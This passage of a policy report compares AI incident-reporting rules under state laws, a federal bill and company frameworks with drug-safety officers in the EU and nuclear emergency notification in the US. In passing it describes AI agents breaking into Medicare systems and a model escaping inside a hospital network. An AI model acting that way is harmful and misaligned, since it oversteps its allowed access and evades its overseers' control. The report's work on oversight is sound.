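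The most urgent notices do not have to go to the portal. When life is in imminent danger, the three state laws require the developer to inform "an authority" appropriate to the incident, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. For a model inside a hospital's network, the local police, the FBI and the state emergency agency might all qualify. This flexibility makes sense because an ambulance service or a local police force may be the one that can help. But the developer has to choose among several agencies, as OpenAI had to in Australia, and the laws give it 24 hours to do so. They do not require the chosen agency to tell the state's AI desk.

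California's office must review each report it receives and may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sharing a report, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law sets no deadline for the review and does not require the office to acknowledge the report, call the company back or warn other possible victims. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, but the office will publish a yearly summary from 2027. Johnson (2025) points out that the summary will be anonymous, so the public will not learn which models were involved.

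The office also has to decide which reports to read first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how incident information is sorted among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If the office sorts reports only in working hours, urgent ones may wait unread, as they could at Services Australia, which checked its mailbox once a day. Better encryption would not prevent that delay.

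The New York State Legislature placed the new office that takes developers' reports in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The office must review the reports and may share them with other government bodies, considering factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. Illinois sends reports both to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the body that administers the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the agency's duty as only to establish "a mechanism" for reports, though an emergency agency is well suited to taking them at night. New York's law uses the same word, and a web form would satisfy either law. The EU's Act and Code do not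 require the AI Office to staff a line at night.

All three states let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict and has been designated for that purpose. New York would still require developers to send it copies of the reports at the same time as they send them to the federal government. California's section has no such requirement, so its emergency office might have to rely on federal officials to forward the information.

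### Fines

Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Amendments lowered the cap from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. New York and Illinois also cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation, but allow up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is about equal to the cost of two days of OpenAI's search for other victims of its agents.

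The New York and Illinois fines apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. At 3%, it would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

If an executive ignored a reporting duty, the AI laws would penalise only the company, though the executive might lose their job.

State law can turn a company's promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and all three states can fine a developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If a company's framework promised that a named officer would telephone the state within an hour, the company would have to keep that promise. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to make vaguer commitments.

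### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists five original cosponsors from both parties. Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

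The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) improves on the state laws mainly in its definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count whether or not anyone was hurt. The escaped model in the hospital would therefore start the 24-hour reporting period while there was still time to save the patients. However, the urgent report would have to go to a law enforcement agency, which is a narrower choice than the states allow and excludes emergency management offices.

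Ordinary reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. A large developer would have to file three contacts, as in New York, and pay $10,000 for each day without a current statement. The bill would define "large" as more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which would bring in some start-ups that state laws do not cover.

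The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would take effect when officials served it on the developer, which would need people available to receive it and carry it out. A night contact therefore matters more here than under any of the state laws, but the bill requires only the same three names. The licensed outside assessors that the largest developers would have to hire could take up to 72 hours to refer even an imminent risk to the Secretary.

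### Safety posts inside the companies

AI developers have created their own safety posts and committees, and they often revise the policies behind them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest of these to an accountable officer. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer oversees how the company carries out the policy and makes the final decision with the chief executive on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The officer also receives staff reports of non-compliance and must promptly tell the board about any that create a material risk of catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. His seniority gave the post influence, but he was also responsible for research that the policy might require him to hold back.

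Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a regulator wanted a single accountable person, that person would have to be Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI added two required reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

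The other three companies' 2025 policies rely more on groups. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers decisions to internal governance councils. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* has a leadership team decide whether to release a model. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* assigns "risk owners" to particular risks, which is useful for tracing responsibility, but these owners are not a contact for outsiders.

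All five companies, or their parents, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories committed to assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for managing risk, but not to naming an officer or providing a 24-hour contact.

These posts mostly concern decisions that companies can schedule, such as whether to release a model next month. A Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to insist that the company staff a night shift and rehearse its response to an incident. The policy does not require that person to be available to a government at any hour, and it probably shouldn't, since that is the duty officer's job.

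### What companies promise to tell governments

Most of the promises in the 2025 policies concern what a model can do. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its baseline level of protection. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The companies can schedule these disclosures in advance, and neither promise would have covered the Medicare break-in, which involved harm from an agent's actions.

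xAI's policy deals with incidents more directly. If the company learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, including loss of control of a model, it would notify the relevant law enforcement agencies immediately. That is a faster promise than any of the statutory limits. It still leaves the choice of agency until the night itself.

OpenAI more recently promised the Australian inquiry that it would inform affected parties at once, but it also set no deadline in hours. To test any of these promises, an official would need a phone number and a time limit for someone to answer.

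### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a model's output in a running job within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the system works as described, a duty officer who decides to stop a training run can do so while still on the phone. The company also says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, which should make halts necessary less often.

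The 35 seconds start with the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and find someone authorized to give it. In the Medicare case, the agent had finished long before OpenAI noticed. A halt would also do nothing about files the model had already left on someone else's server or passwords it had copied. If a government discovers an intrusion before the developer does and has no number to call, officials might need hours to reach someone who can order a halt.

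## Medicines: the qualified person for drug safety in Europe

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing harm from medicines, a definition the European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025) take from the World Health Organization. This work continues for as long as a medicine is on sale, because some harms appear only after far more people have taken the medicine than took part in its trials.

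Every company that holds an EU licence to sell a medicine must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV), who is both an accountable officer and a 24-hour contact point. Like the New York and Illinois AI laws, the EU's medicines rules require a name and a contact number, but they also specify what the QPPV must know and may change inside the company.

### Where the role came from

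Germany had a similar officer before the EU did. Its Medicines Act requires drug companies to appoint a *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, or graduated-plan officer. The name refers to a government plan that sets out, stage by stage, how the authorities respond as a drug risk becomes more serious. The officer collects and assesses reports of risks and coordinates the company's response. German law also makes the officer personally responsible for notifying the authorities, and they can fine an officer who fails to do so.

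The EU created its own version in the 1990s and put the legal duties mainly on the company. As it stood in 2007, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's main law on medicines, gave the QPPV tasks that included setting up and running a system to collect all suspected adverse reactions reported to the company's staff or medical representatives and make them accessible in at least one place in the EU. The QPPV also had to prepare the company's safety reports for regulators.

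The European Parliament and Council rewrote this provision in 2010, and the new version has applied since July 2012. It drops the list and makes the QPPV responsible for "the establishment and maintenance of the pharmacovigilance system" as a whole. The new wording is simpler and somewhat broader, because it covers matters the old list left out, such as staff training and contracts with other companies.

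New legislation will replace the directive. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, and most provisions will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an article by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February keeps the qualified person and the rule about where that person must live.

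### One person and one number

The directive outlines the role. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) adds detail and binds companies directly. Module I of EMA's guidance explains how to comply with both, and Romania's medicines agency, NAMMD, adopted the module's text in *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013). EMA has since revised many of the other modules, but its history of the guidance lists no revision of Module I. The module generally uses "shall" for legal duties and "should" for advice.

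| Requirement | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The QPPV is permanently and continuously at the company's disposal | Directive | Law |
| The QPPV lives and works in the EU (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also count) | Directive; Module I for the three other countries | Law |
| The company gives regulators the QPPV's name and contact details | Directive | Law |
| The QPPV has enough authority to influence the company's safety work | Implementing Regulation | Law |
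| The company documents who stands in when the QPPV is away | Implementing Regulation | Law |
| Each safety system has only one QPPV, who is a human being and not a company | Module I | Guidance |
| The QPPV is the single contact for regulators, 24 hours a day | Module I | Guidance |
| Callers can reach the stand-in through the QPPV's own contact details | Module I | Guidance |
| The QPPV can get information from the safety database at any time | Module I | Guidance |
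| The QPPV can trigger an audit | Module I | Guidance |

The duty to answer regulators 24 hours a day comes from Module I of the guidance. The directive requires that the QPPV be continuously available to the company and that the regulator have the QPPV's contact details, but it does not oblige anyone to answer a regulator's call at night. Module I sets no limit on how long a regulator may have to wait for an answer or a return call.

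Officials at EMA or in any of the thirty countries that apply these rules can use the same number to reach a given company's QPPV. They do not need to know which subsidiary sells the medicine locally or which department handles the problem.

The rules also cover the QPPV's absences well. The European Commission requires the company to record its back-up arrangements in its master file, a document that describes the whole safety system. The QPPV should also make sure the stand-in has all the information needed to do the job. Under Module I, the stand-in should be reachable through the QPPV's own contact details, so an official calls one number and gets whoever is covering. With New York's form, by contrast, an official who gets no answer from the first contact has to try the second and then the third.

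The phone number in the regulator's files can still be wrong. Britain kept the QPPV role after leaving the EU, and its guidance, *Pharmacovigilance requirements*, gives companies 14 days to notify the regulator of a change in the QPPV's details. The regulator then takes up to 30 days to process the notice, so in the worst case officials would have a former employee's number for about six weeks.

Suppose a hospital in Lyon tells the French regulator on a Saturday night that three patients have collapsed within an hour of receiving the same infusion. The regulator calls the QPPV's number to ask whether this has happened anywhere else, and reaches the stand-in, who lives in Denmark. She wakes a database specialist, who searches the company's reports from around the world and finds four similar cases in Spain, all involving one batch. By Sunday morning the regulator can tell hospitals which batch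 to put aside.

The stand-in has answered the regulator's question, but she has no power to stop the infusions herself. She does not need that power, because a national regulator can suspend the use of a medicine in its own country when urgent action is essential to protect health. By contrast, a government that wants to stop an AI model usually depends on the developer to do it.

### Powers inside the company

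A night contact who could only take messages would have been little use to the French regulator. The Implementing Regulation requires the company to give the QPPV "sufficient authority to influence" its safety work, and NAMMD's text of Module I lists what that should mean in practice:

- The QPPV has authority over the master file and the safety system it describes, and can make changes to both.
- The company makes sure that the QPPV receives all relevant safety information. This includes emerging concerns, clinical trials under way, and information held by business partners. The QPPV can also ask for anything else he or she considers relevant.
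- The QPPV can get information from the adverse-reaction database at any hour. If that takes a specialist, the company has to include the specialist in its out-of-hours arrangements.
- The QPPV can trigger an audit, and receives a copy of the plan for correcting whatever each relevant audit finds.
- When the company plans to buy another company or its products, it tells the QPPV as early as possible. The QPPV can then request changes to the parts of the contract that deal with safety.

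The Lyon call would have failed without the provision on database specialists. A senior person who answers the phone at 3 a.m. may be unable to look anything up until the office opens. Under Module I, other staff have to support the QPPV's night duty.

The audit power matters because it lets the QPPV investigate without first persuading the managers whose work is in question. The auditors must have no direct involvement in that work. However, the guidance qualifies the power with "where appropriate" and does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

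"Sufficient authority to influence" is a fair description of the role, since most of these powers let the QPPV find things out and change procedures. The QPPV does not control the budget, and Module I makes managers responsible for providing enough staff and money. When the company prepares urgent restrictions on a medicine, the QPPV provides "input" but does not make the decision. A QPPV who believes that the safety department needs ten more people can write that down, order an audit that confirms it and show the results to the managers, but cannot hire anyone.

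Inspectors can check some of this from documents. The Implementing Regulation requires a job description for the QPPV and an organisation chart that shows where the QPPV stands in relation to other managers. The Regulation does not set a minimum rank, but if the chart shows five layers of management between the QPPV and the chief executive, an inspector may well ask how much influence the QPPV has.

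The record-keeping rules do more for accountability than the job title does. Companies must be able to trace how they investigated each safety concern, how long the investigation took, what they decided, and the date and process of each decision. They must keep a medicine's records while it is licensed and for at least 10 years afterwards. An inquiry can therefore work out who knew what and when, if the information reached the safety system.

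The QPPV does not have to be a doctor, but one without basic medical training must have help from someone who has it, and the company must document that help. The QPPV may also delegate tasks to specialists, such as a safety expert for a particular product, but must keep an overview of the whole system. This arrangement seems realistic for a company with hundreds of products, where nobody could follow every case personally.

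### The reporting clocks

Companies send routine reports electronically to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions, not through the QPPV's telephone. They have 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one, according to FDAnews' *Management, Reporting Timelines For Adverse Reactions Spelled Out* (2012). The 15 days run from when the company learns of the case, and the deadline also applies to serious cases outside the EU.

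The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which amends the 2012 rules, lists only four items that a report must contain to be valid: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected reaction, and the medicine concerned. Nobody has to show that the medicine caused the reaction, so a company has no good reason to hold a report back while it investigates, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Checking a report for four facts is also easier than deciding whether an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

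Low reporting requirements produce many weak reports, since many patients would have had the same headache or heart attack without the medicine. These reports still go into the database, where regulators and companies look for patterns. When a national regulator or EMA has validated a possible pattern that needs further analysis, the authorities have up to 30 days to confirm it. That pace suits a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 and takes months to show up, but it would be far too slow for the patients in Lyon.

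Deadlines are shorter for more urgent problems. Module IX of the guidance, in the version that took effect in November 2017, gives companies three working days to notify regulators of an "emerging safety issue", meaning a problem that may need prompt action because it could have a major effect on patients or on whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. EMA scheduled an update of Module IX for the second quarter of 2026, after the Commission changed the rules on how companies monitor the database.

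The three working days begin once the company has established that the problem meets the definition. If it reaches that conclusion on a Friday afternoon, the notice is not due until Wednesday, even though the QPPV is supposed to be reachable all weekend. The guidance does tell companies to notify as soon as possible, and a responsible QPPV would phone on the Friday. Still, the night-time number mainly helps regulators reach companies, while the formal deadlines for companies to notify regulators are based on office hours.

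### Contractors, shared QPPVs and local contacts

Module I allows a company to contract out the QPPV role instead of employing its own. One person may serve any number of companies as long as he or she can meet all the obligations. Contracting out makes sense for a firm with two old products and few safety reports, because an experienced contractor will probably do the job better than an employee who does it one afternoon a week.

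The disadvantage of using a contractor would show in a crisis, because the contractor may not know the company's staff and may need to find out at midnight who can search the database or approve a warning to hospitals. If two clients use the same ingredient from the same supplier, contamination could affect both at once, and their shared QPPV could properly deal with only one.

A company stays legally responsible for any work it contracts out. The 2025 amendment tightens the rules on contractors in general, mostly from 12 February 2026. Contracts must describe each party's role and how the parties exchange safety data. Contractors must accept audits by the company and inspections by regulators, and they need the company's written consent before subcontracting the work. An auditor can insist on access even if an older contract does not mention it. The amendment does not change the provision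 on the QPPV's qualifications and authority.

The directive's penalties are also aimed at the company. EU countries must make sure that a licence holder that neglects its safety duties faces "effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties", and the clause does not mention the QPPV. A country can go further and penalise the individual, as Germany does with its own officer. Banking offers better evidence on whether personal penalties make people more careful. The EU approach at least avoids punishing the QPPV, who has influence but no budget, for a decision that other managers made.

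National regulators may ask a company to nominate a local contact who reports to the QPPV. This person helps with language and local health systems but does not provide a second point of contact at night. The Czech regulator, SÚKL, says in *Does the contact person for pharmacovigilance issues need to be contactable 24/7?* that the local contact does not have to be available around the clock; during working hours or by the next day is enough. British guidance does not require a deputy for the local contact unless the contact is absent for more than a month.

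This division of labour is sensible, because 30 separate night lines for every company would be expensive and would rarely help. But it means a Czech official with an urgent question at night has to call the QPPV, who may be in Portugal and may not speak Czech.

### Roche

The best-known failure of a drug company's safety reporting in Europe happened at the Swiss company Roche, which had a QPPV as the law required. In 2012 inspectors from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, found serious shortcomings in how Roche handled safety information. EMA announced that June that Roche had received about 80,000 reports through a patient support programme in the United States and had never assessed whether they described suspected adverse reactions that it should have passed on to EU authorities.

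The reports included 15,161 deaths. Many patients in such programmes are already seriously ill, and nobody knew at the time how many had died of their disease rather than of Roche's medicines. Roche had not carried out the assessment meant to identify the cases in which a medicine might have contributed.

EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* reports that EMA opened the procedure on 23 October 2012, at the Commission's request. It covered 19 medicines with EU-wide licences, and the Commission could have fined Roche up to 5% of its annual EU turnover. EMA finished its first report on 14 April 2014. In July 2015 the Commission asked EMA to investigate further, and EMA delivered its final report on 1 July 2016, three years and eight months after opening the case.

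By then it was fairly clear that patients had been lucky. EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche* reported that the additional data had revealed no important new safety concerns, and neither the licences nor the advice to patients changed. The Commission later closed the case without a fine, saying it had considered all the evidence and was satisfied with the company's remedial work. Roche said it had "accepted all the inspection findings" and worked to correct the deficiencies as quickly as possible.

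A modest fine would have recognised the risk Roche took with its patients by leaving 80,000 reports unassessed, without discouraging other companies from cooperating. The actual outcome is defensible, since Roche cooperated, repaired its system and turned out not to have hidden a dangerous side effect. But nobody could have known there was no such side effect while the reports were unread, and leaving them unassessed was equally risky whatever they contained.

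EMA's two accounts do not mention the QPPV, and infringement procedures are confidential, so the public cannot tell what the QPPV knew about the American programme. The several possibilities point to different weaknesses in the role.

The QPPV may not have known that the programme was receiving safety information. The programme was meant to support patients, and the people who spoke to them may not have thought to report a death to the safety department. A QPPV based in Europe would have had little reason to come across these people. This would have been a weak excuse, because the rules in force before July 2012 made the QPPV responsible for a system that gathered *all* the suspected reactions reaching company staff, so the QPPV would have been answerable for the gap even if nobody had pointed it out.

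If the QPPV knew about the programme but not about the backlog, they could probably have discovered it by asking how many reports the programme had received in the last year and how many of those had reached the safety database. Asking such questions is a large part of overseeing a system. The third possibility is that the QPPV knew about the backlog but could not get the staff to clear it. In that case the role lacked power, and more information would not have helped.

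Module I, which took effect shortly after the inspection, deals with the first two possibilities better than the third. Under it, a company should pass on safety information from outside sources and consider training staff in areas such as sales, marketing and medical information. The master file must list the sites where staff collect case reports. Since February 2026, the company's audits must also cover all its pharmacovigilance activities over a set period. But the company draws up these lists itself, and it may leave a patient-support programme off all of them if it does not consider the programme pharmacovigilance.

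As in the Medicare case, a 24-hour number could not have helped, because no regulator knew of the problem until inspectors from outside the company found it.

### Does the role make a difference?

No published study appears to isolate the QPPV's effect on how quickly companies respond to regulators or on how safe medicines are. Comparing the years before and after the 2012 reform would not isolate it, because the reform also introduced quality-system requirements, made all EU countries accept reports directly from patients and set up a new EU committee to assess drug risks.

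Inspection findings cannot settle the question either. They can show that a particular QPPV lacked authority or did not know about a source of reports, which helps the company concerned. But every company that inspectors visit is supposed to have a QPPV, so there is no comparison group of companies without one. The Roche case has the same limitation. It shows that a company with a QPPV can still miss thousands of reports, but not how many similar failures other QPPVs have prevented.

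Lawmakers are keeping the role in the new legislation, which is weak evidence in its favour. Regulators have used it for decades and would presumably have complained if the qualified persons did not answer their calls. But legislatures seldom abolish safety posts, because they would be blamed for the next accident and get little credit for the savings.

Regulators could still compare companies, because they already know whether each one employs its QPPV or hires a contractor, and how many other companies that person serves. They could check whether companies with a shared or contracted QPPV answer urgent requests more slowly or submit more late reports. Small companies are more likely to use contractors, so a fair comparison would have to match companies by size and number of products.

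The 24-hour duty is the easiest part to test. A regulator could call a random sample of 100 QPPV numbers at three in the morning and record how long it takes to reach someone who can search the safety database. It could then ask that person a simple question, such as how many serious reactions to a given product the company has recorded this year, and time the answer. This would take a few staff a few nights, and the regulator would learn of any problems before it needed the numbers in an emergency.

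## Nuclear power: the shift commander and the one-hour call

Every US nuclear plant has someone on site at all hours who can declare an emergency without asking permission. Each plant also has a direct telephone line to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where someone always answers. The NRC built much of this system after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the plant's staff called it and got an answering service.

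### Three Mile Island

At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a pump that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor was running at 97% power, according to the official account reproduced in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page from the local campaign group TMIA. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

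An NRC chronology shows how the news travelled that morning:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.00 a.m. | The accident begins |
| 6.50 | The plant declares a site emergency |
| 7.02 | The plant tells Pennsylvania's emergency management agency |
| 7.10 to 7.45 | The plant tries to reach the NRC's regional office |
| 7.24 | The plant declares a general emergency |
| 7.45 | The regional office opens its switchboard and receives the message |
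| 7.50 | The regional office calls the control room and keeps the line open |
| 8.00 | The regional office activates its incident centre and NRC headquarters hears the news |

Outside office hours, an answering service took calls for the NRC's regional office, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island used the service's log to reconstruct the morning of the accident. The duty officer and the deputy director were both on their way to work when their beepers sounded, and in 1979 they could do little until they reached a telephone. Although the NRC had a contact number, a duty officer and a second person to try, 40 minutes passed between the plant's first attempt to reach the office and its first conversation with NRC staff.

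An earlier delay was longer. The plant took two hours and 50 minutes to declare any emergency because the operators did not understand what was happening to the reactor. A duty to call when the plant behaves in ways the staff cannot explain might have helped, though a faster telephone would not have. The NRC's current rules include such a duty.

Two days later, staff at NRC headquarters misunderstood a radiation reading. A helicopter crew had measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above one of the plant's stacks. The staff had just calculated the same figure for radiation at ground level, so they took the reading as confirmation and advised Pennsylvania to evacuate everyone within ten miles. The governor, Dick Thornburgh, called the NRC's chairman, who told him that evacuation was unnecessary. Later that day President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, to the site as his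 representative, which gave the governor and the White House one well-informed person to ask.

The President's Commission also found that the company, the county, the state and the federal government, which each had a part in protecting the public, had not coordinated some of their written plans. These plans used different systems for classifying accidents and different guidelines for notifying officials, so people could use the same word for an emergency but expect different responses.

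### Dedicated lines and four emergency classes

Within weeks of the accident, the NRC told plants to call within an hour of finding a reactor out of control, and then to keep a line open. It also had direct telephone lines installed between the plants and its operations centre. A formal rule followed on 29 February 1980, listing 12 types of significant event that plants had to report within an hour. *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, a later NRC study of proposed changes, explains that the agency required prompt reports because its ability to make timely decisions depended heavily on how quickly plants told it what had happened. Congress also required immediate notification in the law that authorised the NRC's 1980 budget.

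In November 1980 the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency settled on four emergency classes, the graded levels that a plant declares. The definitions below come from a draft rule circulated with an NRC memorandum, Stello's *CRGR Meeting Number 32 Agenda Modification* (1983). The examples show how the industry's standard scheme classifies a plant that is gradually losing the electricity it needs to keep the fuel cool.

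| Emergency class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | A minor event that could become serious if someone makes a mistake or equipment fails | No power from outside the plant for 15 minutes |
| Alert | A stronger sign of the same kind, which calls for fuller preparation | Only one source of AC power left for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | Significant radioactive releases are likely or under way, but nothing indicates that the core is melting | No AC power at all for 15 minutes |
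| General emergency | Serious core damage is happening or imminent, and the containment could fail | No AC power and little prospect of restoring it in time |

Each emergency class triggers set actions. For example, an alert brings in extra staff, and a site area emergency sends out radiation monitoring teams. A county official who hears "site area emergency" at night can therefore start the right response without knowing how a reactor works. AI incidents may be harder to classify in advance, but classes would help the person who takes the call in the same way.

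The classes also make it easier for the shift manager to decide what to declare. Plants agree on measurable thresholds with the NRC beforehand, and the shift manager compares instrument readings with a chart of them. The chart also has a category for the shift manager's own judgement, since some emergencies will not match any of the thresholds.

### The first 75 minutes

NRC rules require a licensed senior operator, responsible for the whole plant, to be on site whenever there is fuel in a reactor. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must also be in the control room. The NRC examines and licenses each senior operator individually, so a company cannot fill the role at night with someone who has not passed the examination.

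The shift manager becomes emergency director as soon as an emergency begins. Under NRC guidance, this person must be able to start any emergency action "immediately and unilaterally". In this report's terms, the emergency director is a duty officer with unusually wide powers.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the instruments show a reactor losing cooling water fast enough to need its emergency pumps. According to the plant's chart, this is an alert.

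- The shift manager has until 2.15 to assess the readings, choose the class and declare it. The clock starts when the indications are available to the operators, so a slow reader uses up their own time.
- If the declaration comes at 2.15, the plant has until 2.30 to notify state and local authorities.
- The plant must call the NRC immediately after that and by 3.15 at the latest, one hour after the declaration. It must also switch on a data feed to the NRC by then.

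A plant can therefore lawfully wait up to 75 minutes after the first clear readings before calling Washington, but one that follows the word "immediately" will call much sooner.

The NRC forbids plants to use the first 15 minutes to fix the problem and avoid declaring an emergency. Without this rule, a deadline that runs from the declaration would be easy to abuse, because a plant could delay declaring. No similar rule required OpenAI to decide within a set time how serious the Medicare break-in was.

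Nuclear plants notify states before the NRC because states and counties order evacuations and may have to carry them out. The NRC cannot order evacuations and does not operate the reactor. Companies supported this sequence when the NRC revised its rule in the early 1980s.

If the leak gets worse at 2.40 and the readings point to a site area emergency, the shift manager makes a new declaration. The plant notifies the state and counties again within 15 minutes and tells the NRC at once. The shift manager therefore doesn't have to predict at 2.15 how serious the emergency will become.

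#### What the emergency director must decide in person

The emergency director can ask someone else to make the calls and fill in the form. Under NRC guidance, the director cannot delegate decisions about whether to notify outside authorities or what to recommend to them, such as evacuating the nearest towns. Plants' own emergency plans usually also bar the director from delegating the choice of emergency class and permission for workers to exceed normal radiation limits.

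This list leaves no doubt about who should have acted. If nobody calls the county, the emergency director cannot say that the communications team was handling it. The list is also short, which matters because the director is trying to keep a reactor under control at the same time.

These duties require enough staff. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a 2013 training text, makes the company responsible for having enough people on shift to classify the emergency and make the calls without interfering with plant operation. It also says that callers should understand the event they describe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to check that emergency responders had no other assignments that would keep them from responding, according to NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011). An AI developer's night engineer could easily have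 this problem, since the person who understands the model may also be the only one who can stop it, search its logs and talk to the government.

Senior managers arrive over the next hour or so. One of them formally takes over as emergency director, usually in a separate technical support centre, and the shift manager returns to running the plant. The time of the handover is recorded, and until then the shift manager remains emergency director, even if the chief executive is on the telephone.

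#### Permission to break the rules

A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set detailed limits on how staff may operate it. In an emergency, those limits could occasionally stop someone from doing the safe thing. The NRC therefore allows a plant to depart from them when it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action is clearly adequate. A senior operator must approve the departure, and the plant must tell the NRC within an hour.

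This is a good way to give a duty officer power to act. The officer can act in an emergency without the regulator's permission, and the regulator soon learns what the officer did. A frontier developer could adopt the same arrangement for halting an expensive training run, so that a night engineer acts first and explains to the executives afterwards.

The accountable officer is a different person from the shift commander. The NRC's model technical specifications require the company to name a corporate officer responsible for nuclear safety across the plant, and they make the plant manager responsible for its safe operation. These two answer for training, money and maintenance, and the notification calls can be made at night without waking either of them.

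### What plants must report

The NRC's notification rule, 10 CFR 50.72, covers declared emergencies and a longer list of less serious events. The table gives its main triggers, taken from *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

| Limit | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| One hour from declaration | Any of the four emergency classes |
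| One hour | A deliberate departure from the technical specifications to protect the public |
| Four hours | A shutdown that the technical specifications require; an event that sends emergency cooling water into the reactor system; an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor; a safety or environmental event that will lead to a press release or a notice to another agency |
| Eight hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier; a condition that nobody has analysed and that significantly reduces safety; a fault that could have disabled a vital safety function; taking a contaminated person to hospital; a major loss of instruments or communications |

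Several of these events harm nobody. Plants must report a fault that *could have* stopped them from cooling the reactor within eight hours, even though it was only a near miss. The state AI laws mostly require a report only after an injury. Nuclear regulators can list near misses like this one partly because engineers know which systems a reactor depends on.

A US plant that plans to tell reporters about a safety event must also tell the NRC. This press-release trigger is useful because it gives the agency a fair chance of learning about the event before journalists call.

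#### When the clock starts

The time limits for lesser events generally run from when the event occurs. If staff discover an event only after it has ended, the clock starts at discovery, according to the NRC's training manual. Plants do not have to telephone about lesser events discovered more than three years after they happened, which seems a fair limit for an emergency line.

Under the manual, if staff discover only after an undeclared emergency has ended that conditions met the criteria, they can notify the NRC within an hour of the discovery and do not have to declare the emergency. This provision would have suited the Medicare break-in, where nothing was left to halt but the server's owner still needed to know.

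Under the present rules, the emergency classes would probably have led to an earlier call at Three Mile Island, since the plant was losing cooling water from the start and the emergency pumps had come on. But the operators would still have had to recognise what the instruments showed. The deadline for lesser events would not have been enough by itself, because it allows a call as late as eight o'clock after an automatic shutdown shortly after four, and the plant was already trying to ring the NRC at 7.10.

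#### Calling when in doubt

Plants typically make the shift manager responsible for reporting. If it is unclear whether an event qualifies, the people on shift generally report it, and the company can retract the report later by calling the operations centre to explain why. The NRC sets no deadline for a retraction, so an engineering review can take place after the report, when a delay does no harm.

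The caller has to say which emergency class the plant has declared or which group of lesser events applies. Companies objected to this in the early 1980s as a burden. In response, the draft circulated with Stello's memorandum cited many occasions when callers could not tell the NRC whether they were calling because of a legal duty or as a courtesy, so officials did not know how much significance the plant attached to the report. Choosing from a short list takes seconds and is less work than explaining in writing why an event meets a statutory definition, as the state AI laws require.

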